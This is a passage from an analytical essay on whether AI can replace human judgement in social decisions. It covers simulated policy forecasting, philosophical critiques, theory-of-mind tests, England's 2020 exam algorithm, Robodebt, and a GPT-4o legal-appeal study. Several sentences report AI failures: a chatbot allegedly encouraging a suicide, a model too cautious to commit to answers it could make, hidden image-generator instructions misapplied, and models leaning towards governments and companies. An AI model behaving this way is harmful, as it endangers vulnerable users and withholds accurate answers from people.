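Le and colleagues then tested how the messages affected participants' choices. They took 121 cases in which a simulated participant had accepted another's proposal and replayed each one from the same starting point. The participant took the proposed action in 6 per cent of cases with no message, 36 per cent after reading the full pitch, and 41 per cent when the prompt simply listed the action as an option. Messages that look persuasive in a transcript may therefore work only by reminding the participant that an option exists.

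These results are weaker evidence against using dialogue to forecast than they seem. Whether a fixed policy benefits chipmakers may not depend on what they say to anyone. Whether a bill passes depends much more on bargaining, and on that task a system with eight simulated participants and three rounds of discussion scored 0.96, where chance is 0.50. Predictions based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. The system's models were also trained after most of the bills they judged, so they may have known the results. In the comparison of prompts, the labels for gains and losses came from another language model's reading of expert analyses, which are opinions rather than measurements of what happened.

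### What simulated groups can support

The safest use of simulated groups is to suggest reactions that planners have overlooked. A district can check a suggestion by calling a few parents, so it can be useful even if the simulation is unrealistic. However, none of these studies counted how many unexpected real reactions a simulated group would have predicted. A single prompt identified affected groups better than separate simulated participants did, so a district should probably try that first. It would still get many false alarms. On a shorter list of 12 broad groups, one model found 90 per cent of those affected, but about three-quarters of the groups it named were wrong.

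Simulations can also help researchers choose what to test on people. Running all three of Zhu's tasks with 771 simulated groups cost about $980. If a simulation gets the direction of an effect right more often than not, it can help researchers test the more promising designs first, and a mistake wastes a trial instead of harming a city. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and test designs beforehand, not to replace field experiments.

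Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a different kind of simulation to draw up a shortlist from more than two billion possible combinations of 31 measures against political manipulation with AI. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force, and a model fitted to ordinary people's ratings scored how serious the harm still seemed. The search also took account of experts' cost estimates and the public's priorities. The scores measure how much a policy seems to help in a story, and the researchers intend the results as a starting point for deliberation.

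Choosing a policy based on a simulation requires much better evidence. Ye and colleagues propose stricter checks as a claim moves from suggesting a possibility, to explaining why something happens, to recommending a policy. On Bin Tareaf's own three-step scale, only one finding, that groups settle on a shared name, ranked above the lowest step, and none reached the highest.

The most convincing check of a policy claim would be an unpublished experiment that varies the policy between whole communities, as the French study of job counselling did. Researchers would record the simulation's predictions in advance, using several models and several equivalent wordings. The predictions should match the final average, how the reaction develops, and how much people differ. They should also be more accurate than a direct forecast from a single prompt and a simple rule like the one that reproduced the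 decline in contributions.

Such experiments are expensive because each community counts as roughly one observation of how people react to one another. Without one, a city that changes its school hours never learns what would have happened otherwise. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, identify this as a central obstacle to checking simulations. They want someone other than the body that commissioned a simulation to validate it. They would also involve the people being simulated in choosing the scenarios and outcomes, compare the results with those people's own accounts, and give them a formal way to contest the conclusions. Under these proposals, Boston would have shown families the simulated reaction to their own school's new hours before the vote.

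## Whether predicting people amounts to understanding them

Even if a tool could forecast a family's reaction to an investigator's visit as well as the best caseworker, some philosophers and computer scientists would object to letting it decide. They think that judgement requires understanding people and that no machine can do this. If they are right, AI can't replace human judgement even in principle. But they have to show that machines lack this understanding, that good decisions depend on it, and that human officials, who often judge strangers from a file, have it.

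### Actions that depend on shared meanings

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), the philosopher Peter Winch argued that observers can't say what people are doing unless they understand the concepts those people act on. Taylor (1971), in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, gave the example of voting. Putting a cross on a slip of paper and dropping it in a box counts as voting only where people distinguish a real choice from a forced one.

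For Taylor, such meanings belong to a society's practices and are more than opinions that many people happen to hold. He contrasts societies that negotiate with the traditional Japanese village, which valued unanimity so highly that the appearance of two opposing sides would already have broken the consensus. A survey of the villagers' attitudes to bargaining would have asked about something they did not do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

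1. Social actions are what they are partly because of meanings that the participants share.
2. An observer has to interpret those meanings, and can check an interpretation only against other interpretations.
3. Interpreting well takes insight, which neither more data nor formal reasoning can supply.
4. So a method that uses only data and formal reasoning can't understand social actions.

Taylor was attacking political scientists who treated votes and survey answers as plain facts and looked for correlations between them. The Colorado risk score works in much the same way, since it counts earlier referrals without information about what the callers meant. The argument applies less clearly to language models, which developers train on huge amounts of the language people use to negotiate, vote and accuse one another. Taylor himself holds that this language partly makes those practices what they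 are. That doesn't prove that the models have insight, but it makes premise 3 much less obvious in their case.

Taylor also gives three reasons why nobody can predict human affairs exactly. Outside events always interfere. Interpretations are less precise than measurements, and small differences between interpretations can lead to very different forecasts. He thinks the deepest reason is that people redefine themselves. Historians now explain the Puritan rebellion as a change in people's attitude to the sacred, but a medieval Catholic lacked the general concept of the sacred and so could not have foreseen the rebellion in those terms.

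All three reasons apply to human forecasters too, and the third mostly concerns changes much larger than those a court or welfare office has to predict. Taylor accepts that once we take an institution such as voting for granted, we can treat a vote for the Liberals as a plain fact and study what correlates with it. A missed court date is the same kind of fact, because the court's rules already define it.

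Officials need interpretation most before they make a forecast. If a child spends every morning at a neighbour's flat, a screener has to decide whether the parents are neglecting her or have found good help. But a screener from a different background may not see the arrangement as the family does, and Taylor thinks people find it very hard to understand ways of life incompatible with their own. His argument therefore favours someone who knows how the family lives over both the risk score and an official who doesn't.

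The argument is also stronger for individuals than for societies. *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (2000) finds Winch's claims about understanding individuals persuasive, but considers none of his claims about social regularities and institutions well established.

### Skill that people can't put into rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began from what skilled people do. In the 1970s, Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, criticised AI researchers for assuming that they could reduce intelligent behaviour to rules and ignore the body. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, describes five stages in learning a skill such as driving:

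- A novice follows rules, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour.
- An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, whose sounds are hard to describe in words.
- A competent driver has too much to attend to, so he chooses a plan that tells him what to ignore, and he feels responsible if it fails.
- A proficient driver sees at once that he is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake.
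- An expert slows down without deliberating.

Dreyfus argues that expertise consists of trained responses to a great many kinds of situations, and that people develop it only by being emotionally involved in their successes and failures. On this view, a program that follows rules works like a novice.

Dreyfus did not think his argument against hand-written rules ruled out neural networks, which learn from examples. Language models are neural networks, so the argument does not rule them out either. But any two situations are alike in countless ways, and he saw that a network may group them by a similarity no person would notice. To learn human skills, it has to respond to the same similarities as people do. Dreyfus thought people generalise alike largely because they have human bodies.

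Some simulated players became far less cooperative when researchers changed only the layout of their instructions. People seem very unlikely to react so strongly to layout, so this looks like the failure Dreyfus described. But language models also forecast the average results of unpublished experiments well, which they could hardly have done if they generalised in ways completely unlike people. The models seem to respond to some of the similarities that matter to people and miss others, so an agency would have to test them on its own task.

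Chess also counts against Dreyfus. He uses it as an example of intuitive expertise because excellent players need only five to ten seconds a move. But chess programs without bodies have been stronger than any human player for many years. A machine may therefore be able to do a task well without doing it the way people do.

His account also gives reasons to doubt the expertise of many officials. A driver who takes a bend too fast feels the car skid, but a hotline screener may never learn what happened to a family she decided not to investigate, and a judge can't learn whether a defendant he jailed would have come to court. If expertise depends on experiencing success and failure, years in such a job may not produce it. This would help explain why experience made almost no difference to experts' accuracy in the comparisons with statistical rules.

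### A stake in the result

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished calculating from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought people should not hand certain decisions to computers, whatever the machines could do. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguished "reckoning" from "judgment". For Smith, judging means holding oneself responsible to the world, which requires caring whether one has got it right. He concludes that present computers reckon but do not judge, because nothing matters to them in this way.

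In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita argues that such decisions have both a factual side and a moral side. The moral side concerns how to treat people and what we owe them, and people learn about it by living with others. DeVita argues that an artificial system can't have those experiences, so it would lack the moral knowledge these decisions need, even after training on a vast number of human judgements.

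DeVita is responding to the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who suggested how a system could help choose who receives a donated kidney. Surveys would first show which features people consider morally relevant, such as age and time on the waiting list. Designers would then correct for bias and add ethical rules, and the system would apply the result to the facts of each case.

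DeVita's main example is an emergency room with more crash victims than its staff can treat at once. The doctors keep revising their priorities as the situation changes, and he believes this mixture of facts and values is "too complex to compute", mainly because he can't see what data structure could represent it. This is weak support, because nobody had to design a data structure for ordinary conversation before language models could take part in one. He also cites lawsuits alleging that a chatbot encouraged a suicide and a killing. Those allegations are serious, but he acknowledges such cases are rare and does not compare their frequency with how often people fail in similar situations.

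The argument from stakes gives better reason to think that machines don't care about anything than to think that every part of a decision requires caring. Patients may be better off with an accurate forecast from a machine that doesn't care about them than with a poor one from a doctor who does. Caring matters more when somebody has to notice that a rule has produced a cruel result and refuse to apply it.

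Officials don't always care about each case either. Someone who handles 40 files a day may mainly want to finish them. But an institution can give her a reason to care by making her explain her decisions to the families and holding her accountable for mistakes. It is not clear what would give software such a reason. This supports Weizenbaum's view that people should keep making certain decisions even if a machine would be no less accurate.

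### Minds and societies as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a claim about what is mathematically possible. Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Barry Smith a philosopher, and the first edition of their book appeared in 2022. An anonymous review, *Your Book Review* (2023), condenses their argument:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people, would require software that emulates the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
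2. That system is complex and constantly changing.
3. Mathematics can't model such systems in a way that lets a computer emulate them.
4. So AGI is impossible, at least on computers.

A complex system, in this sense, evolves, exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, and has no fixed set of possible states. The second edition also has a chapter arguing that machines will not master social interaction.

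The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate the opposite with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average growth across all players and the long-run growth for a single player are

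$$\frac{1.5+0.6}{2}=1.05\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$$

Average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, while a typical player loses about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 130 times the starting amount because a few players win enormous sums, but the typical player has about half a per cent of the money left. Advice based only on the average would be bad for most players.

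Developers estimate a machine learning model's future error from past cases. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this works only if future cases come from the same distribution. Human behaviour keeps changing, so a model with a low error on past cases may have a high error on later ones. The same problem arises when people change their behaviour in response to a risk score.

The lack of a guarantee does not make a model useless. Suppose a tool is wrong in a share $R_0$ of familiar cases, and a share $\delta$ of next year's cases are of a new kind, in which it is wrong with frequency $R_{\text{new}}$. Its overall error rate will be

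$$R_1=(1-\delta)R_0+\delta R_{\text{new}}\leq(1-\delta)R_0+\delta$$

If the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of familiar cases and 5 per cent of next year's cases are new, its overall error rate can't exceed 14.5 per cent, even if it gets every new case wrong. As Landgrebe and Smith could point out, nobody knows the share of new cases, $\delta$, in advance, but an agency can check recent cases to see whether errors are rising. A caseworker also doesn't know how quickly her past experience becomes less relevant as families change.

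The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) separates two arguments in their case. According to the argument from emulation, software can't copy the brain because the brain is too complex. According to the argument from coping, people manage to live among complex systems, but a machine could do so only with adequate models of those systems. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) counts a model as adequate if its predictions are reliable enough for the context in which someone needs them, so a model can be adequate for one decision but not another. He doubts that good approximations are always out of reach, and points to NASA's successful missions to asteroids.

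Few social decisions require a copy of a brain. The New York bail algorithm ranked defendants by risk better than judges did, although it worked nothing like a judge's mind. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models are possible, and in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they compare a partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. Weather forecasts are very useful, which suggests that partial models of people could be too. The 2026 paper also says that language models are very effective at programming if somebody reviews their output carefully, which is how a decision aid is used. Even if AGI were impossible, a school district could still benefit from a good forecast of how many families would object to an earlier start time.

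Landgrebe and Smith answer other objections more successfully. One is that a sufficiently large neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They answer that this theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that people's behaviour follows one stable function. Another objection is that the brain is a physical system, which a computer could in principle simulate. They answer that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of about $10^{26}$ particles, and that even a perfect copy of one brain would not forecast the world around it. But neither answer shows that a machine has to copy the brain to be intelligent. *Your Book Review* notes that the brain does much more than think, so it is unclear how much of it a machine would need.

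Landgrebe and Smith also distrust high test scores, because the questions may have been in the models' training data. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on one programming test. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions. Leaked solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct programs. Leaks can't explain the language models' success in Vivalt's forecasting study, which used only results released after the models' training data ended.

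### Right answers in new cases

A functional reply to all four arguments is that a system understands people, in the sense that matters for decisions, if it responds correctly across a wide enough range of new cases. On this view, it doesn't matter how the system does so, or whether it has a body or cares about the outcome. We apply much the same test to people, since we can't look inside a colleague's mind before trusting her with a case.

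Psychologists have tests for one part of understanding people, inferring what others believe and intend. In the best known, a girl puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves the marble to a box. Asked where the girl will look for it, a child who understands that her belief is now false will say the basket. James Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave language models and 1,907 people a broader set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse than people at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up questions suggested that it could usually make the right inference but was too cautious to commit to an answer.

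A model can correctly identify what someone knows but fail to use that information to predict or judge their behaviour. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories about people who lack an important fact. In one, Mary takes a can of crisps to the till without knowing that they are mouldy. GPT-4o usually identified what the person knew, but it correctly predicted what they would do only 49.5 per cent of the time, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable only 15.3 per cent of the time. When the researchers reminded the model of its earlier answer and prompted it to reason about what the person knew, these figures rose to 93.5 and 94.7 per cent.

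This gap matters for social decisions because a welfare officer may know that a father never received a letter but still has to see that it was reasonable for him to miss the appointment. The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are weak evidence about current systems, though, because both models are now old and many newer ones reason at length before answering without needing such prompts. The stories also state the important facts outright, while a real official usually has to find them out.

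Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, rejects the functional reply altogether. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it gives the right answer in 120 tests, we know only that it works for those 120 pairs of numbers. We trust a pocket calculator because we also have a theory of how it works, from which we can infer that it will work for other numbers. Worden argues that nobody can have a usable theory of a neural network with billions of connections, so we can infer nothing about other cases from the tests it passes.

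That conclusion is too strong. If a program is wrong in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, the chance that it will pass $n$ randomly chosen tests is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A program with an error rate of 2.5 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 120 tests in a row. So a program that passes all 120 probably has an error rate below 2.5 per cent, even if nobody knows how it works. The calculation requires that the tests are a random sample of the cases the program will face, and it doesn't identify which cases the program will get wrong. Worden is right that the errors may be serious and may occur in cases that look almost identical to ones the program got right.

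Nobody has a complete theory of how a social worker's brain works either, and agencies rely on her training and record. Worden accepts that using a neural network for medical diagnosis might be beneficial if it does better than doctors in the same circumstances, though he expects many objections. In general, he wants a separate system to check a network's output and block anything harmful. For social decisions, that system would need a reliable model of how people behave, which critics of AI say nobody can build.

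### Decisions without a precedent

Even a large random sample of past cases can't show how a tool will handle a situation that has never occurred. Felin and Sako argue in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that AI learns from past data, while many of the most important decisions concern a future for which there are no data yet. People have an advantage in these decisions, they argue, because a person can reject the available evidence, form a theory of what might work and run an experiment to test it. Airbnb's founders did this when investors and lodging experts told them that travellers would not stay in strangers' homes.

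The column supports its view of AI with puzzles that language models got wrong. In one, Alice has four brothers and one sister, and the model has to work out how many sisters her brother has. The correct answer is two, because Alice is also his sister, but many models answered one. These failures date from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about what AI can do now and even poorer evidence about its permanent limits.

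The Airbnb example has a different weakness. We remember the founders who ignored the evidence and succeeded, but not the many who did so and failed. A welfare office also has less freedom to gamble, because the families it deals with would suffer if it guessed wrong. Felin and Sako cite evidence that data-driven investors favour start-ups resembling past successes, and that these start-ups are less likely to become major successes. This is a risk for any institution that wants to try something new. But they also cite a finding that disagreement among expert judges is the best predictor of a start-up's success, and software could easily measure disagreement.

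Felin and Sako's most useful point is about experiments. A school district might suspect that families would accept an early start if it came with free after-school care, although no survey or past timetable suggests this, and it could test the idea at one school. Felin and Sako say that such steps "cannot be automated", but they don't show why a language model could not propose the same trial. The district would still have to decide whether to run it, since it would affect real families.

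Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, makes a similar argument about organisations. He says good decisions require reflexive judgement, the ability to ask whether an organisation is pursuing the right target and whether its categories still fit. A tool starts from a fixed definition of the problem, and its precise answers discourage people from questioning that definition. In one of his examples, an American welfare system required a fixed address, so homeless people who qualified for benefits could not get them. The software could not detect that its own form was the problem.

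Przegalinska replies that organisations suppressed this kind of questioning long before they had AI. She cites research showing that they usually correct errors within their existing rules without asking whether the rules are right. She also cites a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which the organisation's culture and routines kept people from recognising that something was wrong. She adds that software has in some cases made it easier to question decisions, because an organisation can examine and compare the patterns in them. She considers the overall evidence mixed.

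The welfare example fits both accounts. A clerk who met a homeless applicant would see the problem immediately, but if the rules required an address, she might have to refuse the application anyway. The applicant needed someone who could see that the form was wrong and had the authority to set it aside. A language model that read the whole application might well notice the problem too, which the older software could not, but that would not settle whether the model should have the power to make an exception.

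Researchers cannot test every unprecedented case, but they can test whether a person or a tool can identify unusual ones. The few bail judges who outperformed an algorithm seem to have had some of this ability, and the language models in Vivalt's study could partly signal their own uncertainty. An agency could test this directly by adding unusual cases to a tool's ordinary workload and counting how many it refers to a person. It could also give its staff the same files and count how many unusual cases they notice.

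## Who decides what counts as a good outcome

Even a tool that caught every unusual case would need someone to choose its objective, which is the quantity it is built to predict, raise or lower. Social decisions usually have several aims, some of which nobody measures. An aim that designers leave out of the objective has no effect on the output, however much people care about it.

### How a missing aim changes a ranking

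Solove and Matsumi describe a law school whose algorithm looks for applicants who will pass the bar exam and get a well-paid job. Such a tool may pass over people who would go into politics, journalism or low-paid public-interest work. Suppose the school gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 for the aims it measures, and Ana gets 0.90 and Ben 0.70. The school also wants to supply lawyers to rural counties that have none. There is a 5 per cent chance that Ana will work in one and a 50 per cent chance that Ben will. If $w$ is the importance of this aim relative to the measured ones, their full scores are

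$$\text{Ana: }0.90+0.05w\qquad\text{Ben: }0.70+0.50w$$

Ben ranks higher when $w$ is above about 0.44. A tool that leaves out the aim in effect sets $w$ to zero. Better forecasts of exam results and salaries won't correct this, and past records can't determine what $w$ should be, because that depends on what the school values.

The owner of an AI tool usually decides what counts as a good outcome. Susienka notes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a bank may design a credit tool mainly to avoid bad loans, even if the tool also rejects safe borrowers. Those borrowers would presumably give more weight to avoiding wrongful rejections. Adding another aim can also produce bad results. Google gave its Gemini image generator hidden instructions to show a diverse range of people, and in 2024 the generator produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. The instructions made sense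 for pictures of scientists, but nobody had specified when they shouldn't apply.

Some aims can't be scored one person at a time. A college may want a balanced class, so the value of admitting one musician depends on how many other musicians it has admitted. Solove and Matsumi think machines struggle with decisions like this, which need both consistency and exceptions. Optimisation software can balance a class if somebody specifies the mix they want, but exceptions are harder because the college often discovers them only when a particular person applies.

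### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. The education secretary directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to have grades awarded with a national distribution similar to earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual expected the rankings to be more reliable than the grades, since research had found that teachers are better at comparing students than at forecasting grades.

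For A levels, the exams that decide most university places, a model then worked out how many of each grade a school should get in each subject. In simplified form, the share of students receiving grade $k$ was

$$P_k=C_k+(q_k-p_k)$$

Here $C_k$ is the share of the school's students who got that grade over the previous three years. Both $q_k$ and $p_k$ are forecasts of that share based on results in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. The first is for this year's students and the second is for the earlier ones. The difference between them adjusts for a stronger or weaker year group.

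Suppose a school's past results in history were 10 per cent A, 30 per cent B, 40 per cent C and 20 per cent D. This year's 20 students have slightly better GCSEs, which moves five percentage points from D to A. The class therefore gets three As, six Bs, eight Cs and three Ds. The top three students in the teacher's ranking get the As, the next six get the Bs, and so on, regardless of the grades the teacher proposed.

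The model gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, counting past and present entries together, because a few past results are a poor guide to how the next student will do. Teachers' grades were usually generous, so students in small classes tended to benefit.

### Accurate totals and unreliable individual grades

Ofqual met the aim it was given. Using the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level grades at A* (the highest) from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a year. Under the model, the share at A or above rose by only 2.4 percentage points.

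A correct national total is compatible with a lot of individual errors. Imagine 1,000 classes of 20, in which every student has a 25 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, these classes earn about 5,000 As between them, but chance makes the number vary from class to class, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20\times0.25\times0.75}\approx1.9$$

Many classes would therefore get three As and many would get seven. A model that gives every class five As produces the right total, but it denies As to some students who would have earned them and gives As to others who would not have.

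Exceptional students faced a larger problem. If a school had never had an A* in a subject and the 2020 group was no stronger overall, even a brilliant student could not get one. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes an attempt to find such students before results day. Depending on the method, the search flagged 0.3 or 0.4 per cent of entries. But no one could know what those students would have scored in an exam, so Ofqual left these cases to appeals.

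Ofqual also considered predicting each student's grade from their earlier results. The correlation between GCSE and A-level results is typically between 0.57 and 0.71, so GCSE results account for a third to a half of the variation in A-level grades. Ofqual thought it wrong to decide an individual's future on that basis.

Students got their A-level results on 13 August. Tes' *A levels 2020* reports that 39.1 per cent of grades were below the teachers' estimates and 2.26 per cent were above them. The remaining 58.7 per cent matched, according to Schools Week. Many of the reductions were probably justified, because almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. But neither Ofqual nor the students could tell which reductions were unjust.

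Ofqual tested its predictions on 2019 data, and in 51 of 55 A-level subjects the predicted grade was within one grade of the real one for more than 90 per cent of students. But a student whose university offer required an A could lose the place if the prediction was one grade too low.

After students protested in the streets, the government and Ofqual backed down on 17 August and said each student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The Royal Statistical Society's Sharon Witherspoon, quoted in AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020), said the lack of transparency had distressed thousands of students and threatened trust in statistics.

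Unlike Boston's officials, who had overlooked family routines, these officials had considered the exceptional student. They saw the problem but could not measure it, and they went ahead with the aim they could measure. The model produced what ministers had asked for, and the fault lay largely in using it to decide each person's grade.

### Faults in the teachers' grades

Using teachers' grades instead meant giving up the aim of keeping grades comparable between years. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher than the exam grades of earlier years. The increase was slightly larger at private schools and in small classes, and it varied between subjects. Students with the best earlier results gained least, since they were already close to the top grade.

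These differences did not amount to a new pattern of favouritism. All the measured characteristics of students and schools, apart from earlier attainment, explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in A-level grades. But the study compared teachers' grades with exam results from other years, since nobody sat exams in 2020. If exams already favoured some groups and teachers favoured them to the same extent, the study would have found no change.

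Other research does find bias, though not always in the same direction. A 2009 study by Burgess and Greaves compared teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds with externally marked tests. The teachers gave lower marks to Black pupils, pupils from poor families and pupils with special educational needs. But university admissions data from 2016 showed that teachers were more likely to overpredict the grades of Black and Asian applicants. Stratton and colleagues conclude that such effects are usually small and the findings often conflict.

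### Robodebt

Australia pays several welfare benefits by the fortnight and reduces them when a recipient earns money in that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, a government scheme later known as Robodebt looked for overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the figures did not match and the recipient supplied no further evidence, the system divided the annual income equally among the fortnights of the period in question.

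This income averaging is accurate for people with steady wages and can be badly wrong for others. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, in which she earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. If the benefit is 600 dollars and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, then

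$$\text{supposed overpayment}=13\times0.5\times(1000-100)=5850$$

She owes nothing, but the system computes a debt of 5,850 dollars because it spreads a correct annual total wrongly over the year.

Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch usually checked it, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Under the new scheme, the department sent the recipient a letter and left her to find old payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. If she did not reply or could not find them, the department relied on the averaged figure. This moved the burden of proof from the state to the recipient. By the end of 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year.

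In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient, the government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and the Federal Court ruled accordingly. In 2021, another judge approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

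*Нарахував вигадані борги* (Nesterenko, 2026), a Ukrainian broadcaster's account, treats the episode as a warning about machines that lack empathy and don't understand context. It reports that some people paid debts they did not owe because they wanted to avoid court, and that others killed themselves. The software's lack of empathy explains little of this harm. The central calculation was a division that a clerk could have done on paper, and the resulting debts would have been just as false and unlawful. The royal commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and that the proposal put to cabinet the next year left this out.

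Automation made the policy much more harmful. Checking each case took staff time, which had limited how many people the department could pursue. An employee doing the checks might also have noticed that a debt made no sense. People chose to remove the checks, but the savings that made this attractive came from the software.

Robodebt involved no learning or prediction, so it is poor evidence about what AI can do. It is much better evidence about the effects of replacing human judgement, and it suggests that an institution should work out which errors its staff were catching before it removes them. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that Australia's federal government now plans rules for automated decisions, with the Attorney-General in charge.

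### A war-crimes appeal decided by judges and a language model

In both of these cases people could say what had gone wrong, but with legal judgment it can be unclear whether anything has. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by forces he had supplied. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

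The experiment varied the description of the defendant and the precedent. In some versions, the defendant regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, while in others he showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. This difference had no obvious bearing on the legal question. Each version also included one of two real precedents, only one of which required proof of specific direction. Each judge decided one of the four versions, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version.

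GPT-4o was about 22 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when precedent supported doing so, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges were about 35 points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and precedent had no significant effect on them. The gap was widest when the defendant was sympathetic but precedent was against him. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so in about 40 per cent of cases.

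None of the judges mentioned sympathy when they explained their decisions. In three cases, a judge's explanation supported the opposite of the judge's decision, which never happened with GPT-4o. The judges had only an hour, so such contradictions are probably less common in court. The findings still weaken one argument for having humans decide, which is that they can tell people the real reasons for a decision.

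Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account and to do the same. It then mentioned the defendant's good works in its explanations but dismissed them, and his character still had no significant effect on the result. So stating an aim in the instructions does not guarantee that a model will act on it. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, mostly gave similar results. A few treated the sympathetic defendant differently, in one case by being harsher on him. None of the models tested is among today's strongest.

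GPT-4o looks like the better judge if judges should apply the law as written, a view called formalism. Legal realists reply that judges have always bent rules that would produce a bad result, and that the law needs this. Posner and Saran say there is no objective standard for settling the matter. They still lean towards the human judges, because GPT-4o decided much as 91 law students had, and few people would say that students make better judges than professionals.

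That argument is circular. If the students applied the law more faithfully, their inexperience does not show that they were wrong, and experience hardly improved accuracy in the comparisons of experts with statistical rules. The realist defence also fits this case poorly, since a judge who lets a war criminal's later charity work decide an appeal has not obviously corrected a bad rule. However, the study tested only 31 judges on one unusual case, and neither precedent was binding. A judge might also have taken remorse as evidence about the defendant's intentions at the time.

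Posner and Saran extend their point to the New York bail study. Judges who weighed the seriousness of the charge departed from the law's single aim, getting defendants back to court, but they may have served other aims that the public shared. Those aims can't excuse all the judges' mistakes, because the simulated algorithm also reduced violent crime.

A language model may also favour some interests without anyone having decided that it should. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models 25 legal questions about what is reasonable and compared the answers with those of human participants. One question asked how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removing them from the country. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but varied less, and they tended to favour governments and companies. They were also closer to those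 of white, male, older or more educated respondents. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they asked the models for only a number, without reasoning. An agency that let such a model decide would still adopt its leanings.

### The pull towards what can be counted

Solove and Matsumi argue more broadly that automation gradually changes what a decision is about. An algorithm needs data, and some considerations are much easier to turn into data than others. Once a score exists, people give more weight to what it covers. A court that debates how accurately a tool predicts reoffending may spend less time on whether reoffending should determine the sentence. Only officials who depart from the score have to justify themselves.

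One of their examples, which involves no AI, is the U.S. News & World Report ranking of American law schools. The schools consider the magazine's formula crude, and when some of them withheld data in protest, the magazine switched to an even simpler one. People use the ranking because it makes a complicated choice look easy.

The example supports the claim about counting but weakens the claim about machines, since institutions relied on grades, quotas and league tables long before they had algorithms. Language models might partly reverse the trend, because they can take account of a reference letter or a caller's story. Someone must still tell the models how much the letter should matter, and an institution will find it easier to check them on outcomes it already counts, which are also the ones people learn to game.

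Solove and Matsumi also argue that algorithms make bias worse by applying it consistently to everyone, whereas human bias varies between officials. But this variation does little to help the person who gets a harsh official. A fault that affects everyone in the same way is also easier to find. Outsiders could examine the single formula used for England's grades, but they could not have examined every teacher's reasoning.

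### The claim to a human decider

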